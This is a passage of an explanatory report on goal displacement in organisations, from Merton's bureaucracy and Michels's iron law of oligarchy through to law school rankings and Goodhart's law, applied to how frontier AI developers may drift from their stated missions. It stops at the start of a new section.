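# Goal displacement in AI developers: how research organisations lose their stated aims

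## What goal displacement is and how to recognise it

Goal displacement occurs when people in an organisation come to treat a means, such as a rule, a score, a budget or the organisation's own survival, as an end in itself. The term comes from the sociology of organisations, where scholars applied it first to political parties and government offices and later to hospitals, charities and universities. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a newer case. Several of them have declared in charters and legal filings that their purpose is to benefit humanity. To pursue that purpose they need high test results, revenue, investors and a position near the front of the field, and people can come to want each of these for its own sake. Whether that has happened is a question of fact, so a useful definition must allow for the possibility that it hasn't.

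The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its standard wording in an essay on bureaucracy, first published in 1940 and included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Officials begin by following rules because the rules serve some purpose of the office. In time they follow them regardless of the purpose, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", meaning that people come to want for itself something they once wanted for what it brought. Merton traced the change to the strict discipline that large offices have to instil in their staff.

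One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen had declared his intention to become a US citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition and had stayed on land to which the United States had a claim. The officials applied the rule to the letter, but it is hard to see how this served the rule's purpose.

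Merton called the process "familiar" and listed earlier versions of it in a footnote. One was the political scientist Harold Lasswell's remark that human beings are distinguished by their infinite capacity for making ends of their means. The psychologist Gordon Allport had described how a motive can outlive the need that produced it. Merton saw his essay on bureaucracy as complementing Allport's account by examining which social arrangements encourage this change.

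Robert Michels is usually credited with first noticing the pattern in organisations, in his 1911 study of German socialist parties and trade unions. *Organizations*, a set of encyclopedia articles from the 1960s by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, describes Merton's concept as already implicit in Michels's work. The party leaders Michels studied needed a strong organisation to carry out a radical programme. They became so concerned with protecting the organisation that they replaced the programme with a moderate one that their powerful opponents could tolerate.

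A short dictionary entry, *goals-displacement*, also credits Michels, but its definition is wider than Merton's. It covers any case in which other goals replace the ones an organisation's founders set it up to pursue. The Townsend organisation, an American group that promoted the interests of older people, began with political action and ended with recreation and fellowship. This is displacement only on the dictionary's definition, because fellowship was a by-product of the campaign and nobody had taken it up as a way of winning. University grades fit both definitions. Kerr (1995) points out in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* that teachers use grades as a means of passing on knowledge, to motivate students and tell them how they are doing. Kerr adds that grades have come to matter more to employers and graduate schools than the knowledge they stand for.

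Merton's narrower sense is more useful because it identifies a specific mechanism that an observer can look for. In this report, goal displacement means that something an organisation's members adopted as a means to its stated goal has replaced that goal. Mission drift is a looser term for any gradual movement away from a stated aim, whatever the cause.

### Official and operative goals

To recognise goal displacement, an observer has to know what an organisation's goals are. Charles Perrow's *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) proposes inferring them from operating policies, and distinguishes official goals from operative ones. Official goals are the general purposes that an organisation puts forward in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends that it seeks through its actual policies, and they show "what the organization actually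 is trying to do".

Perrow studied a hospital where control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. Its official goals changed only slowly in those years, but its operative goals changed a good deal. The hospital had served poor Jewish patients and came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles. Emphasis shifted from teaching towards research. The managers also started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, though their predecessors had avoided such competition.

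A gap of this kind does not prove displacement. Official goals are deliberately vague, because a vague goal offends nobody. Kerr's example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care, which most people accept until somebody specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will have to wait. Every organisation must settle such priorities, so its operative goals always contain more than its charter. The hospital's turn towards research would count as displacement only if the staff had taken up research to serve the poor and had then let it replace that service.

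### Three things that resemble displacement

In goal succession, an organisation openly adopts a new goal after reaching or giving up its old one. The usual example is the American polio charity, now called the March of Dimes, which turned to other diseases. Perrow, in the encyclopedia articles by Blau and colleagues, points out that someone who takes the charity's goal to have been research on disease, or its own preservation, will conclude that only the means changed. Any end can serve as a means to a further end, so an observer who is free to choose which end counts as the goal can find displacement in any organisation or in none. Observers can avoid this problem by taking the goal from a document the organisation issued and keeping to that goal throughout.

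A research group that switches methods in response to new facts has changed its means but not its goal. Keeping a method that no longer works looks more like displacement, but may just be inefficient. Perrow suspected that this was true of many published cases. In some, the organisation's means were rigid or badly chosen but its goal had not changed, and in others the researcher studying it had applied an unrealistic standard of performance. Perrow also defended following rules, because many organisations would fall into disorder if employees ignored the rules and acted on their own interpretations of the organisation's purpose. Balchen's officials could have made the same defence, since a rule that produces a silly result in one case may still serve its purpose across many.

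Insincerity differs from goal displacement because founders who never meant what they declared had no such goal to displace. Kerr lists hypocrisy as a separate reason why rewards and professed hopes diverge, and gives the example of American judges who campaign on promises to be tough on crime. In many places where the law bars prosecutors from contributing, defence lawyers largely fund those campaigns, and they may be getting exactly the judges they wanted. Telling insincerity from displacement requires evidence of what the founders wrote to each other in private at the beginning and what they first spent money on, because the two look alike later.

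### A test with three conditions

These distinctions yield a test. An organisation has undergone goal displacement if:

1. it had a stated end, which its founders or leaders meant when they declared it;
2. its members adopted something else as a means to that end;
3. when the means and the end conflict, decisions follow the means, and nobody with authority avows a change of end.

The score and the aim must actually conflict. If the same project serves both, an observer can't tell from the organisation's choice which one it is pursuing.

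A hypothetical laboratory has a charter that commits it to helping rural clinics diagnose illness, and donors gave money on that promise. In the first year, the staff chose to measure progress with a fixed set of 2,000 medical examination questions. This was reasonable because, in early trials, the versions of their software that answered more questions correctly also missed fewer diagnoses in the clinics. Three years later, the laboratory can afford only one of two projects. The first would train the software on more examination questions. In a pilot, this raised the score from 86 to 91 per cent but did not change the number of diagnoses that clinics missed. The second would teach the software to cope with incomplete patient histories. Its pilot cut missed diagnoses from 12 in every 100 patients to 8, but the score fell from 86 to 85 per cent. Knowing both results, the directors fund the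 first project, leave the charter unchanged, and present the 91 per cent score in the next annual report as progress for rural clinics.

This is goal displacement, but it would not be if the facts were slightly different. If the directors had announced that they were leaving clinics to others and would now make study aids for medical students, that would be goal succession, and the donors could decide whether to stay. If they had found a fault in the clinic pilots, published it, and fallen back on the score as the best remaining evidence about missed diagnoses, they would have revised a plan. If letters from before the founding showed that the founders had only ever wanted a high score to help them sell the company, the charter would have been a pretence from the start.

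Any ambitious organisation can offer a defence that is harder to judge. The directors explain that a score of 91 will win a large grant, which will pay for the patient-history project next year. If so, the score is still a means, though an indirect one, and the choice may well be right. An outsider should then find that the directors can name the sum they need, that the project starts when the money arrives, and that the laboratory loses interest in the score if the funders do. If the grant instead pays for another round of drilling, and the directors make the same argument for the year after, the defence becomes less convincing. A single budget is not enough to settle the matter, especially because, as Perrow noted, organisations often have several incompatible goals and attend to them in turn.

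An organisation can meet the test for goal displacement even if nobody in it has admitted or noticed the change. Merton thought that members of a bureaucracy seldom fully realise that their rules have stopped serving their purpose. Displacement differs from an honest mistake in how people respond to evidence. People who value a score as a means will drop it, perhaps slowly, once they learn that it no longer tracks what they care about, while people for whom the score has become the end will find reasons to keep pursuing it.

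### Whether organisations have goals at all

The strongest objection to all this is that organisations have no goals to displace. Petro Georgiou argued in 1973 that scholars had simply assumed that organisations have goals and had hardly ever asked whether they do. Georgiou instead described an organisation as something like a marketplace, where employees, managers, investors and customers each contribute something and take something away, whether pay, prestige or interesting work. What the organisation does at a given moment is the outcome of their bargains. This picture drew on Chester Barnard, who had described organisations in 1938 as systems in which participants make contributions in return for inducements, and on Richard Cyert and James March, who had written in 1963 that people have goals but "collectivities of people do not". On this view, the invented laboratory's researchers wanted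 publications, its directors wanted a grant and its donors wanted to feel that they had helped a clinic. Their bargain favoured the clinics last year and the score this year, but neither was the laboratory's "real" goal.

Herbert Simon argued in 1964 that theorists need the notion of an organisational goal, but that it easily leads them to treat the organisation as a single actor. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, a review of the research, takes up this point. An explanation of displacement therefore has to identify which people gained from the score, who could have objected and what they would have lost by objecting. For the same reason, an operative goal is best understood as a summary of many decisions, and it need not be anyone's motive.

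The test survives the objection because it does not require an organisation to have a mind. Anyone can compare an organisation's later decisions with dated texts such as a charter, an application for tax exemption, or a letter in which a charity promises donors how it will spend their money. People gave money, accepted jobs or granted tax relief on the strength of such texts. The laboratory's donors would have a fair complaint about the drilling project even if organisations are marketplaces. If anything, that theory strengthens their complaint, since the promise was one of the things they bargained for. The test does not depend on the stronger position that Petrosyan (2019) defends in *Whirling in between the personal and the impersonal*, that organisational goals are closely tied to personal ones but not reducible to them.

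### AI developers and their stated aims

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model is a program whose abilities come mostly from training. Engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The company then tests the model, decides whether to release it, and sells access to the public and to other businesses. All of this is expensive, so the company has to keep raising money.

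Developers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems on which a model earns a point whenever its program passes a set of hidden checks. The best score reported so far is called the state of the art. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark score or by the votes of users, who typically see two anonymous answers to the same question and pick the better one. Benchmark scores are a means to other goals. Researchers use them to find out whether a change to a model has helped, and companies use them to persuade customers and investors.

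The ends that three leading developers declare are much alike:

- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, describes its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.
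- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exists "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal standing of such declarations. Google DeepMind's sentence comes from a web page, and its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Anthropic's comes from its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public benefit, and it also has a separate trust. OpenAI began as a non-profit and told the tax authorities in 2016 that its goal was to benefit "humanity as a whole". It has since become a public benefit corporation too, and its mission text changed along the way. Its charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

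Lévesque concludes that all of these companies, whatever their legal form, choose money over mission when the two are in tension. If so, their operative goals differ from their official ones, but this is goal displacement only if a means has become an end. OpenAI and Anthropic can plausibly say that they sought capital to pursue a mission, so for them the question is whether particular decisions put money ahead of that mission. Google was earning profits for its shareholders long before it had an AI mission, so a decision at Alphabet that puts revenue ahead of public benefit may be open to criticism without being goal displacement.

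The missions are worded so broadly that it is hard to show when the means conflict with the end. Almost any product benefits somebody, and a company that wants to stay at the frontier can argue that humanity is better off with it there. It is easier to tell when a decision breaks a narrower commitment, such as a promise to publish research, to devote a given share of computing power to safety, or to hold a model back until it has passed certain tests.

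## How rules, leaders and allies turn means into ends

Merton traced goal displacement to the discipline of large offices, Michels to the position of paid leaders, and the American sociologist Philip Selznick to the outside supporters that an organisation needs. Each account identifies people who gained from the shift in goals or grew used to it. Each rests on thin or local evidence. Later researchers found organisations where the expected shift did not happen, or happened openly.

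### Rules that outlive their reasons

Merton argued that an office handling thousands of cases needs officials who act predictably, and that strict devotion to regulations makes them predictable. To be safe, the office instils more devotion than the work requires. Merton compared this surplus to the extra strength an engineer designs into the supports of a bridge. The surplus makes officials loyal to the rules themselves, and they stop asking what each rule is for. They then cannot adapt when an unforeseen case comes up, so the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in that case.

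Career incentives strengthen officials' devotion to the rules. Officials win promotion by seniority, receive fixed pay rises and can expect a pension, so they gain steadily if they keep to the rules and take a risk if they depart from them. Seniority also removes most rivalry between colleagues, who come to defend their shared interests against the public and even against the politicians above them. Merton repeats an account of British officials who felt slighted by an incoming elected superior. They withheld information, or sent more documents than the newcomer could sign, let alone read. Merton thought self-interest explained only part of such resistance. Officials also take pride in their craft, and they can come to see a procedure as morally right in itself, although their office introduced it for purely technical reasons.

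Merton connected this with "trained incapacity", the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. He borrowed an example from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens that have learned to come for food at the sound of a bell also come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them. Trained incapacity can occur without any change of ends, since the chickens still want food. It becomes part of goal displacement when people keep defending a routine after someone has shown them that it no longer works.

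Merton had little evidence for this account. He took the story of Balchen, the Antarctic pilot, from a book by Thurman Arnold, which took it from a *Chicago Tribune* report of June 1931. In that report, the officials explained that they could not count the expedition's base as American soil without ruling on an international question over which they had no authority. That is a respectable reason, and it suggests that they may have been thinking about the purpose of at least one rule. Merton's evidence on the coldness of clerks is also mixed. Unemployed men at the Greenwich labour exchange complained of the clerks' superior manner, but E. W. Bakke, who recorded the complaints, found that the clerks were in a hurry and saw little sign of harshness.

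The essay ends by calling for empirical studies. One of Merton's open questions was whether bureaucracies change people's personalities or select people whose personalities already suit them. If offices mostly attract people who value security, discipline and promotion explain less than Merton's four steps suggest. The essay makes a plausible case that displacement can happen this way, but it does not show how often it does.

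### Leaders who need the party

The organisation Michels knew best was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), then the world's largest socialist party, which won about a third of the national vote in 1912. The party promised to make Germany democratic and claimed to be democratic itself. Michels, in *Oligarchy* (1970), a set of extracts reprinted from his 1911 book, argues that the party's size made democratic self-government impossible. Ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every question, so they appoint delegates.

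At first, members control their leaders closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers let nobody negotiate with employers without a written authority signed by every member, and some early English unions chose their delegates by lot. As the work becomes more complicated, it requires legal knowledge, debating skill and committee experience, and the party starts hiring and training full-time officials. The SPD opened a school for them in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement and 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 had to return to manual labour, and Michels remarks that such students tended to resent the party for it.

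Once in office, the officials are hard to replace, because ordinary members have their own jobs and do not know how the party is run. Michels thought this indispensability was a leader's main source of power. For example, when a colleague proposed changing the rules of an earlier German workers' association in 1864, its leader, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the colleague. Michels's argument, which he summed up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

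A small group could control a party and still carry out its programme, so oligarchy alone is not goal displacement. Hugo Drochon (2020) describes the further steps that lead to it in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*. Officials who used to be workers now live on a party salary, at about the level of small shopkeepers. Their interests diverge from those of their former workmates, and their loyalty shifts to the party that supports them. They put its survival ahead of its doctrine and its members' demands, usually with the best of intentions. In Michels's words, the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself".

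Michels later applied this reasoning to the First World War. The doctrine of the European socialist parties required them to oppose the war, but most did not. Michels argued that the parties depended on the national state for their existence and could not risk a fight with it. This nearly meets the three conditions for displacement, because the programme conflicted directly with the safety of the organisation and the leaders chose safety. But SPD members of parliament had other reasons to vote for war funds in August 1914, including fear of a Russian invasion and the patriotism of their own voters, so the vote alone cannot show which reason was decisive.

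Michels relied on narrow, first-hand evidence. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) dates his active membership of the SPD to 1902–07, and an encyclopedia entry, *Michels, Robert*, traces his portraits of orators and party congresses largely to personal experience. Much of that experience came from the university town of Marburg. Drochon reports that small artisans and independent craftsmen dominated the party there, and that its many printing workers deferred to university-educated people such as Michels. This may have led Michels to think that members everywhere were docile. Max Weber, his mentor, made this point in December 1910 after reading an advance copy of the book, and wrote that industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant.

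Weber also argued that party officials and members had power over each other. A shoemaker has a skill that the customer lacks but depends on the customer's money, and officials similarly depend on members' votes and fees. Michels, by contrast, assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their officials had betrayed them. Drochon points to later scholars who concluded that most members preferred better living conditions. If they were right, the officials who quietly gave up on revolution were doing what the members wanted. The party's official goal would still have differed from its operative one, but the officials' need for the party would not have been the cause.

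Michels's step from one party to a universal law is weaker still. Socialist parties opposed oligarchy on principle, so he took its appearance among them as "conclusive proof" that the tendency exists in every organisation with definite ends. In 1966 the political scientist Dankwart Rustow called this reasoning "brilliantly fallacious", arguing that the experience of Europe's social democrats did not carry over to other parties. Darcy Leach added in 2005 that Michels had not clearly defined oligarchy or said what would count as evidence against the law.

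In the German text, Michels claims that organisation implies a *tendency* to oligarchy, which is more modest than the famous English slogan. Jacobin accepts at least that much for large parties. In the 1915 English edition, Michels named two things that work against the tendency: education, which makes members better able to criticise and control their leaders, and competition between parties. He dropped the list from the 1925 edition, by which time he had moved towards fascism.

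### Allies who gain a say

Selznick, who had studied under Merton, examined the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US Congress created in 1933 to build dams, control floods, produce electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Private power companies fought the TVA, and many people in the valley distrusted it as a federal agency. Selznick spent about a year there during the Second World War, interviewing staff and reading files, and published the results in 1949 as *TVA and the Grass Roots*.

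The TVA's directors had announced that they would work through the valley's existing institutions. For farming, this meant the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the colleges. Its own agricultural staff came to speak for the colleges inside the agency, and the colleges and their allies defended the TVA in the valley and in Washington.

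Selznick defined co-optation as taking outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the outsiders receive seats, titles and some of the administrative work, but little power. In informal co-optation, they gain real influence over decisions, usually without public acknowledgement, and the organisation changes its policy in return for their support.

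The TVA's clearest concession concerned land. It had at first planned to buy wide strips around its reservoirs and keep them in public ownership, but its agricultural staff opposed public ownership of farmland, and the TVA cut back its purchases. It also took the colleges' side against the Farm Security Administration, another federal agency, which helped poor farmers and tenants. Staff who disagreed were in a weak position because the TVA had declared partnership with local institutions a democratic principle. The TVA had adopted the partnership as a means of developing the valley, but it put the partnership first when the two conflicted over land.

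A defender of the TVA could reply that the concessions on farming were worth making. The dams were built and the electricity programme survived. If the concessions protected the rest of the TVA's work, the directors traded a lesser aim for a greater one, as any organisation with several aims sometimes must. Selznick could not observe what would have happened without the concessions. It is also unclear how far the TVA was yielding to a threat, because Harcourt Morgan, one of its three original directors and a former president of the University of Tennessee, had believed in the colleges from the start. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, attributes much of its development to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of the policies that Selznick explained by the agency's need for protection may simply have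 been the choices of whoever won the fights within and around it.

Selznick's book is still the best documented of the three original studies, because it follows particular decisions and the people who pressed for them. But it covers only one agency, so it cannot show that every organisation with powerful allies will yield to them as the TVA did.

### Survival without displacement

Leaders often want their organisation to outlast its original purpose. Two American organisations for which this became a live question took different courses.

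Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government should pay 200 dollars a month to retired people over 60, on condition that they spent it within the month. Clubs across the country campaigned for the plan and had around two million members at their peak. Congress passed a different pension law in 1935, the economy later recovered, and most of the members left. Sheldon Messinger (1955) found that the leaders of the remaining organisation put more and more effort into keeping members and raising money, through social events and the sale of branded goods such as vitamins, and less into the pension campaign.

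Townsend's followers had built the organisation as a means of winning pensions. Messinger's account implies that its leaders came to run social events to keep it alive. If so, this was goal displacement even in Merton's narrower sense.

The March of Dimes, the polio charity, faced the opposite problem, because it succeeded. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a national trial in 1955. As polio disappeared, the charity still had thousands of experienced volunteers, and in 1958 it announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. David Sills, who interviewed its volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), had expected the charity to find a new goal because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio.

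The charity's leaders may have wanted to preserve their organisation as much as the Townsend clubs' leaders did. But they had achieved their stated aim and openly announced the next one, so this was goal succession. Their skills in raising money and funding research were also useful against other diseases, while the clubs had a single plan that Congress had declined to adopt. A wish to survive therefore leads to goal displacement only when leaders pursue survival at the expense of an aim they still claim to hold.

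The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organised parties competed in the union's regular elections, and sitting leaders sometimes lost. Each party was eager to expose the other's misconduct. Local unions that valued their independence had founded the national union and kept much of their autonomy. Printers tended to spend their free time together, partly because many worked at night, so they could discuss union affairs without going through the leadership. The gap in pay and status between leaders and members was small, and a defeated president could return to the trade without great loss.

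That last fact matters for Michels's argument that officials cling to the party because they have so much to lose by leaving it. The typographers had weakened that motive and built up an opposition that could take over. Lipset and his colleagues still agreed with Michels that all organisations have oligarchic tendencies. They had chosen the union because it was unusual, so the case disproves an iron law but shows little about how often the tendency prevails. The book is mainly about who governed the union and does not test directly whether democratic control kept the union to its aims, although leaders who face an organised opposition will find it harder to abandon an aim that the members care about.

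Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that the fate of a movement's organisation depends on public feeling, on its relations with other organisations and on whether it has succeeded or failed. The cases here fit that view. Displacement followed, or probably followed, where the original aim had become hard to pursue or out of reach and the people in charge depended on the organisation or its allies. It was weaker or absent where leaders could lose office without much hardship, where an organised opposition could replace them, or where they openly announced a new aim. Sociologists chose these few cases because they were striking, so they are useful for deciding where to look for displacement but not for estimating how often it happens.

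### What carries over to a young firm

Many companies that build AI are young and fast-growing, with few settled rules and high staff turnover. Merton's account fits such firms poorly because their employees do not expect a job for life and seniority counts for little. An engineer who may leave within two years has no strong reason to become attached to a procedure that a colleague recently wrote. If the firm has a rule about testing its products, the greater danger may be that employees care too little about it.

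Merton also thought that private firms had less conflict with the public, because a dissatisfied client can go elsewhere. But customers protect only their own interests, and a stated aim of benefiting humanity covers many people who will never buy anything from the firm. The idea of trained incapacity fits AI developers better than the idea of devotion to rules. People who succeeded with one method are likely to keep trusting it, and fast growth can put them in charge of large departments before anyone has checked whether the method still works. If promotion depends on a numerical target, staff can also come to treat the target as an end in itself, as Merton's officials did with rules.

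The first half of Michels's argument, about how organisations lose their democracy, barely applies to a firm, because founders and investors control it from the first day. The second half, about how people come to need the organisation, applies in a different form. A skilled engineer can find another job far more easily than an SPD official could, but an engineer whose wealth is mostly in company shares still needs the company to do well. Lassalle's threat to resign can also work in any firm whose staff and investors think its leader is irreplaceable.

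Staff who joined because of the stated aim can leave if the firm neglects it, so a firm that needs them must take their views into account. But once they have gone, they cannot form the kind of lasting opposition that the typographers had. Titus Gregory noticed a related problem in students' unions, where between a quarter and a half of the members leave each year. The elected leaders come to depend on permanent staff, who are the only people who remember how things work. In a young firm with high turnover, the founders and a few early executives may be the only people left who remember what the firm promised and why.

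Selznick's mechanism applies most fully to AI developers because it requires neither age nor an elaborate rulebook. The TVA was less than ten years old when Selznick began studying it. A firm that cannot pay for its own equipment needs backers who can, and they may ask for a say in its decisions. A backer's seat on the board is weak evidence of co-optation, since it may bring little power. It would be better evidence if managers dropped a plan that staff had made to serve the firm's stated aim after a backer objected to it, much as the TVA gave up its wide strips of public land.

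## Why countable measures crowd out aims that cannot be counted

Goal displacement can begin because one aim is easier to see than another, even without rigid officials, entrenched leaders or powerful allies. Warner and Havens (1968) argued in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* that the less tangible an organisation's goal is, the more easily something tangible replaces it.

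A church may exist to deepen its members' faith, but nobody can observe faith directly. Attendance, donations and progress on a new hall are easy to measure, and these measures help the minister decide how to spend the week and what to tell the congregation at the end of the year. A fall in attendance brings complaints at once, while a decline in faith may bring none because nobody can prove it. In time the hall gets most of the attention, although nobody decided that it mattered more than faith. This theoretical argument gives a reason to look for displacement in churches and schools before brickworks, but it doesn't show how common displacement is in either.

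*Holding accountability to account*, a paper on performance measures in public services, recounts how Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating police forces, libraries, fire departments and other city services. They concluded in 1938 that numbers were mostly unsuitable. The services' objectives were hard to define, and most services had several, so an evaluator would have to judge how much each one mattered. Even a good figure would not show who deserved the credit. For example, a fire department in a town of old wooden houses will see more fires than one in a town of brick houses, however skilled its crews are. An AI developer that promises to benefit humanity faces the same difficulties in a severe form, and benchmark scores are the numbers most readily available to its researchers.

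### An employment agency that counted interviews

In *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, the sociologist Peter Blau (1955) describes an American public employment office he observed, which was supposed to find jobs for the unemployed and workers for employers. Superiors at first judged the interviewers mainly by how many interviews they held. An interviewer could raise that number by keeping each conversation short, and gained nothing by telephoning employers on behalf of somebody who was hard to place. Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, a summary of a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway, reports that public employment interviewers judged in this way rushed through their interviews and placed very few applicants. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and managing performance in organizations*, writes of Blau's agency that interviews are worth nothing if nobody contacts employers,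 however hard the interviewers work.

The managers then added other figures, including the number of placements and the share of interviews that led to one, which corrected the first fault but introduced new ones. Interviewers now had reason to favour applicants whom an employer would take quickly, because those who needed a long search hurt their records. Some interviewers hid job openings from their colleagues to fill the openings themselves. Blau compared a group of interviewers in the office who competed over their records with a group who shared openings. The group that shared filled a larger proportion of its openings, so competition reduced placements.

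A blog post about Austin's book, *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), adds details about what seems to be the same agency. Management wanted to know whether people were still in their jobs six months later, but employers had no interest in answering, so management counted placements instead. Interviewers placed unqualified people and destroyed the records of interviews that had not produced a placement. Because the post is a retelling of a retelling, these details deserve less trust than Blau's own observations. If they are accurate, the interviewers had found a way to improve the ratio of placements to interviews without helping anyone.

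The interviewers had personal reasons to care about their records, and they acted on those reasons. Whether the agency's purpose had changed depends more on the managers. They replaced a count that was failing, which suggests that they still treated the numbers as a means to an end. The agency is therefore a good example of a measure redirecting work, but a weaker one of goal displacement.

Ridgway collected similar cases elsewhere. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs. Adding more measures did not solve the problem, because employees then had to guess how much of one to give up for another. Combining the measures into a single weighted score removed the guesswork, but when the US Air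 Force tried this, morale fell and crews turned against each other.

*Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) draws on British experience to explain how measurement can go wrong even when everyone means well. An interviewer who sincerely wants to help the unemployed may see a rising number of placements as proof of having helped them.

### Law schools and their rank

Unlike the employment agency, which chose its own measures and could change them, American law schools have been judged by measures chosen by a magazine. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990. For many years, its formula based 40 per cent of a school's score on surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25 per cent on the selectivity of its admissions, 20 per cent on its graduates' success in finding jobs, and 15 per cent on its spending, staffing and library.

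The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how rankings affect schools in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They interviewed well over a hundred deans, administrators and professors, visited several schools, attended professional meetings and analysed admissions figures. They call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring or ranking them. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), their later article for general readers, describes what happens when the results come out. Some schools celebrate with champagne and bonuses, while others hold emergency meetings and staff fear for their jobs.

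Law schools worked on the components of the ranking formula they could control. They moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), often at the expense of students who needed it more. They printed brochures for professors at other schools, who would fill in the reputation survey. In admissions they gave the LSAT more weight than they thought it deserved. Some schools raised their median score without making any student better prepared, by steering promising applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, because the formula then counted only full-time students.

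Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind these changes. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term Merton coined in 1948 for a false belief that people make true by acting on it. If a school falls ten places because of a trivial difference in its figures, strong applicants go elsewhere, and the following year its median LSAT score really is lower. Professors who answer the reputation survey know little about most schools and tend to remember last year's ranking. University administrators may also consult the ranking when they divide up their budgets. Schools then reshape themselves to suit the formula, which makes it look like a better description of them.

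The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. One law school may train lawyers for poor rural counties and another for Wall Street, but ranking both on the same list makes them rivals. The list also turns differences too small to matter into differences in rank, and it hides any aim that the ranking formula leaves out. A school that deliberately admits talented people with poor test scores looks like one that can't attract applicants with higher scores.

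Much of this evidence consists of what administrators told the researchers, and a dean has a motive to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. The admissions figures are less open to this doubt. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found in 2006 that law schools that rose in the ranking drew more applications and better-qualified students the next year. Law schools may be an extreme case, though, because one ranking dominates their field. Business schools have several rankings, so a dean whose school does badly in one can advertise another.

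It is less clear that rank became an end in itself. Espeland and Sauder report that most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence, but cannot ignore how applicants, alumni and employers respond to them. A dean can therefore argue that scholarships for high scorers protect the supply of students and money that the school's other work depends on. The hypothetical laboratory's directors defended their examination score similarly, but the dean's argument is stronger because a fall in rank does real damage. That damage does not make the loss of a scholarship any easier for a poorer student, and a whole profession can give up part of its purpose in this way while most of its members regret it.

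### The laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Two well-known generalisations describe what goes wrong with such numbers. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Governments had noticed a steady relationship between the amount of money in circulation and other economic quantities. When they tried to use it to steer the economy, banks and borrowers changed their behaviour and the relationship broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, since he described only a tendency.

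The psychologist Donald Campbell's law, which Austin quotes from a 1979 article, is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first effect is close to Goodhart's law. The second is on the work itself, as when teaching turns into drill for a test.

Both laws differ from goal displacement, which concerns an organisation's purpose. A purpose can survive the failure of its measure. A central bank can drop an indicator that has stopped working and still pursue stable prices, and a school board that finds teachers drilling their pupils can abolish the test. Displacement can also happen without any measure, as when Merton's officials became attached to a rule. The laws are relevant because they explain how a measure and an aim stop moving together. The people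 in charge then have to choose between the two, and displacement occurs if they knowingly stay with the measure while still professing the aim.

Staff can distort a measure even when no bonus depends on it. Austin distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform, like a dashboard light that warns of low oil. The same figure can serve both purposes. A report that a software project is three weeks late can help a manager decide where to send more programmers, or whom to pass over for a pay rise. Staff cannot be sure how the manager will use the report, so they act as if it will affect their pay. Austin mocks the popular comparison between a manager and a pilot reading cockpit instruments, because the people a manager measures also control the readings and fear losing their jobs.

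Ridgway, whom Austin quotes, noted that people probably treat even a purely informational measure as a definition of "the important aspects of that job". This may be the main way measures change an organisation's purpose, since new employees learn its aims partly by seeing what it counts.

### Paying for one task out of two

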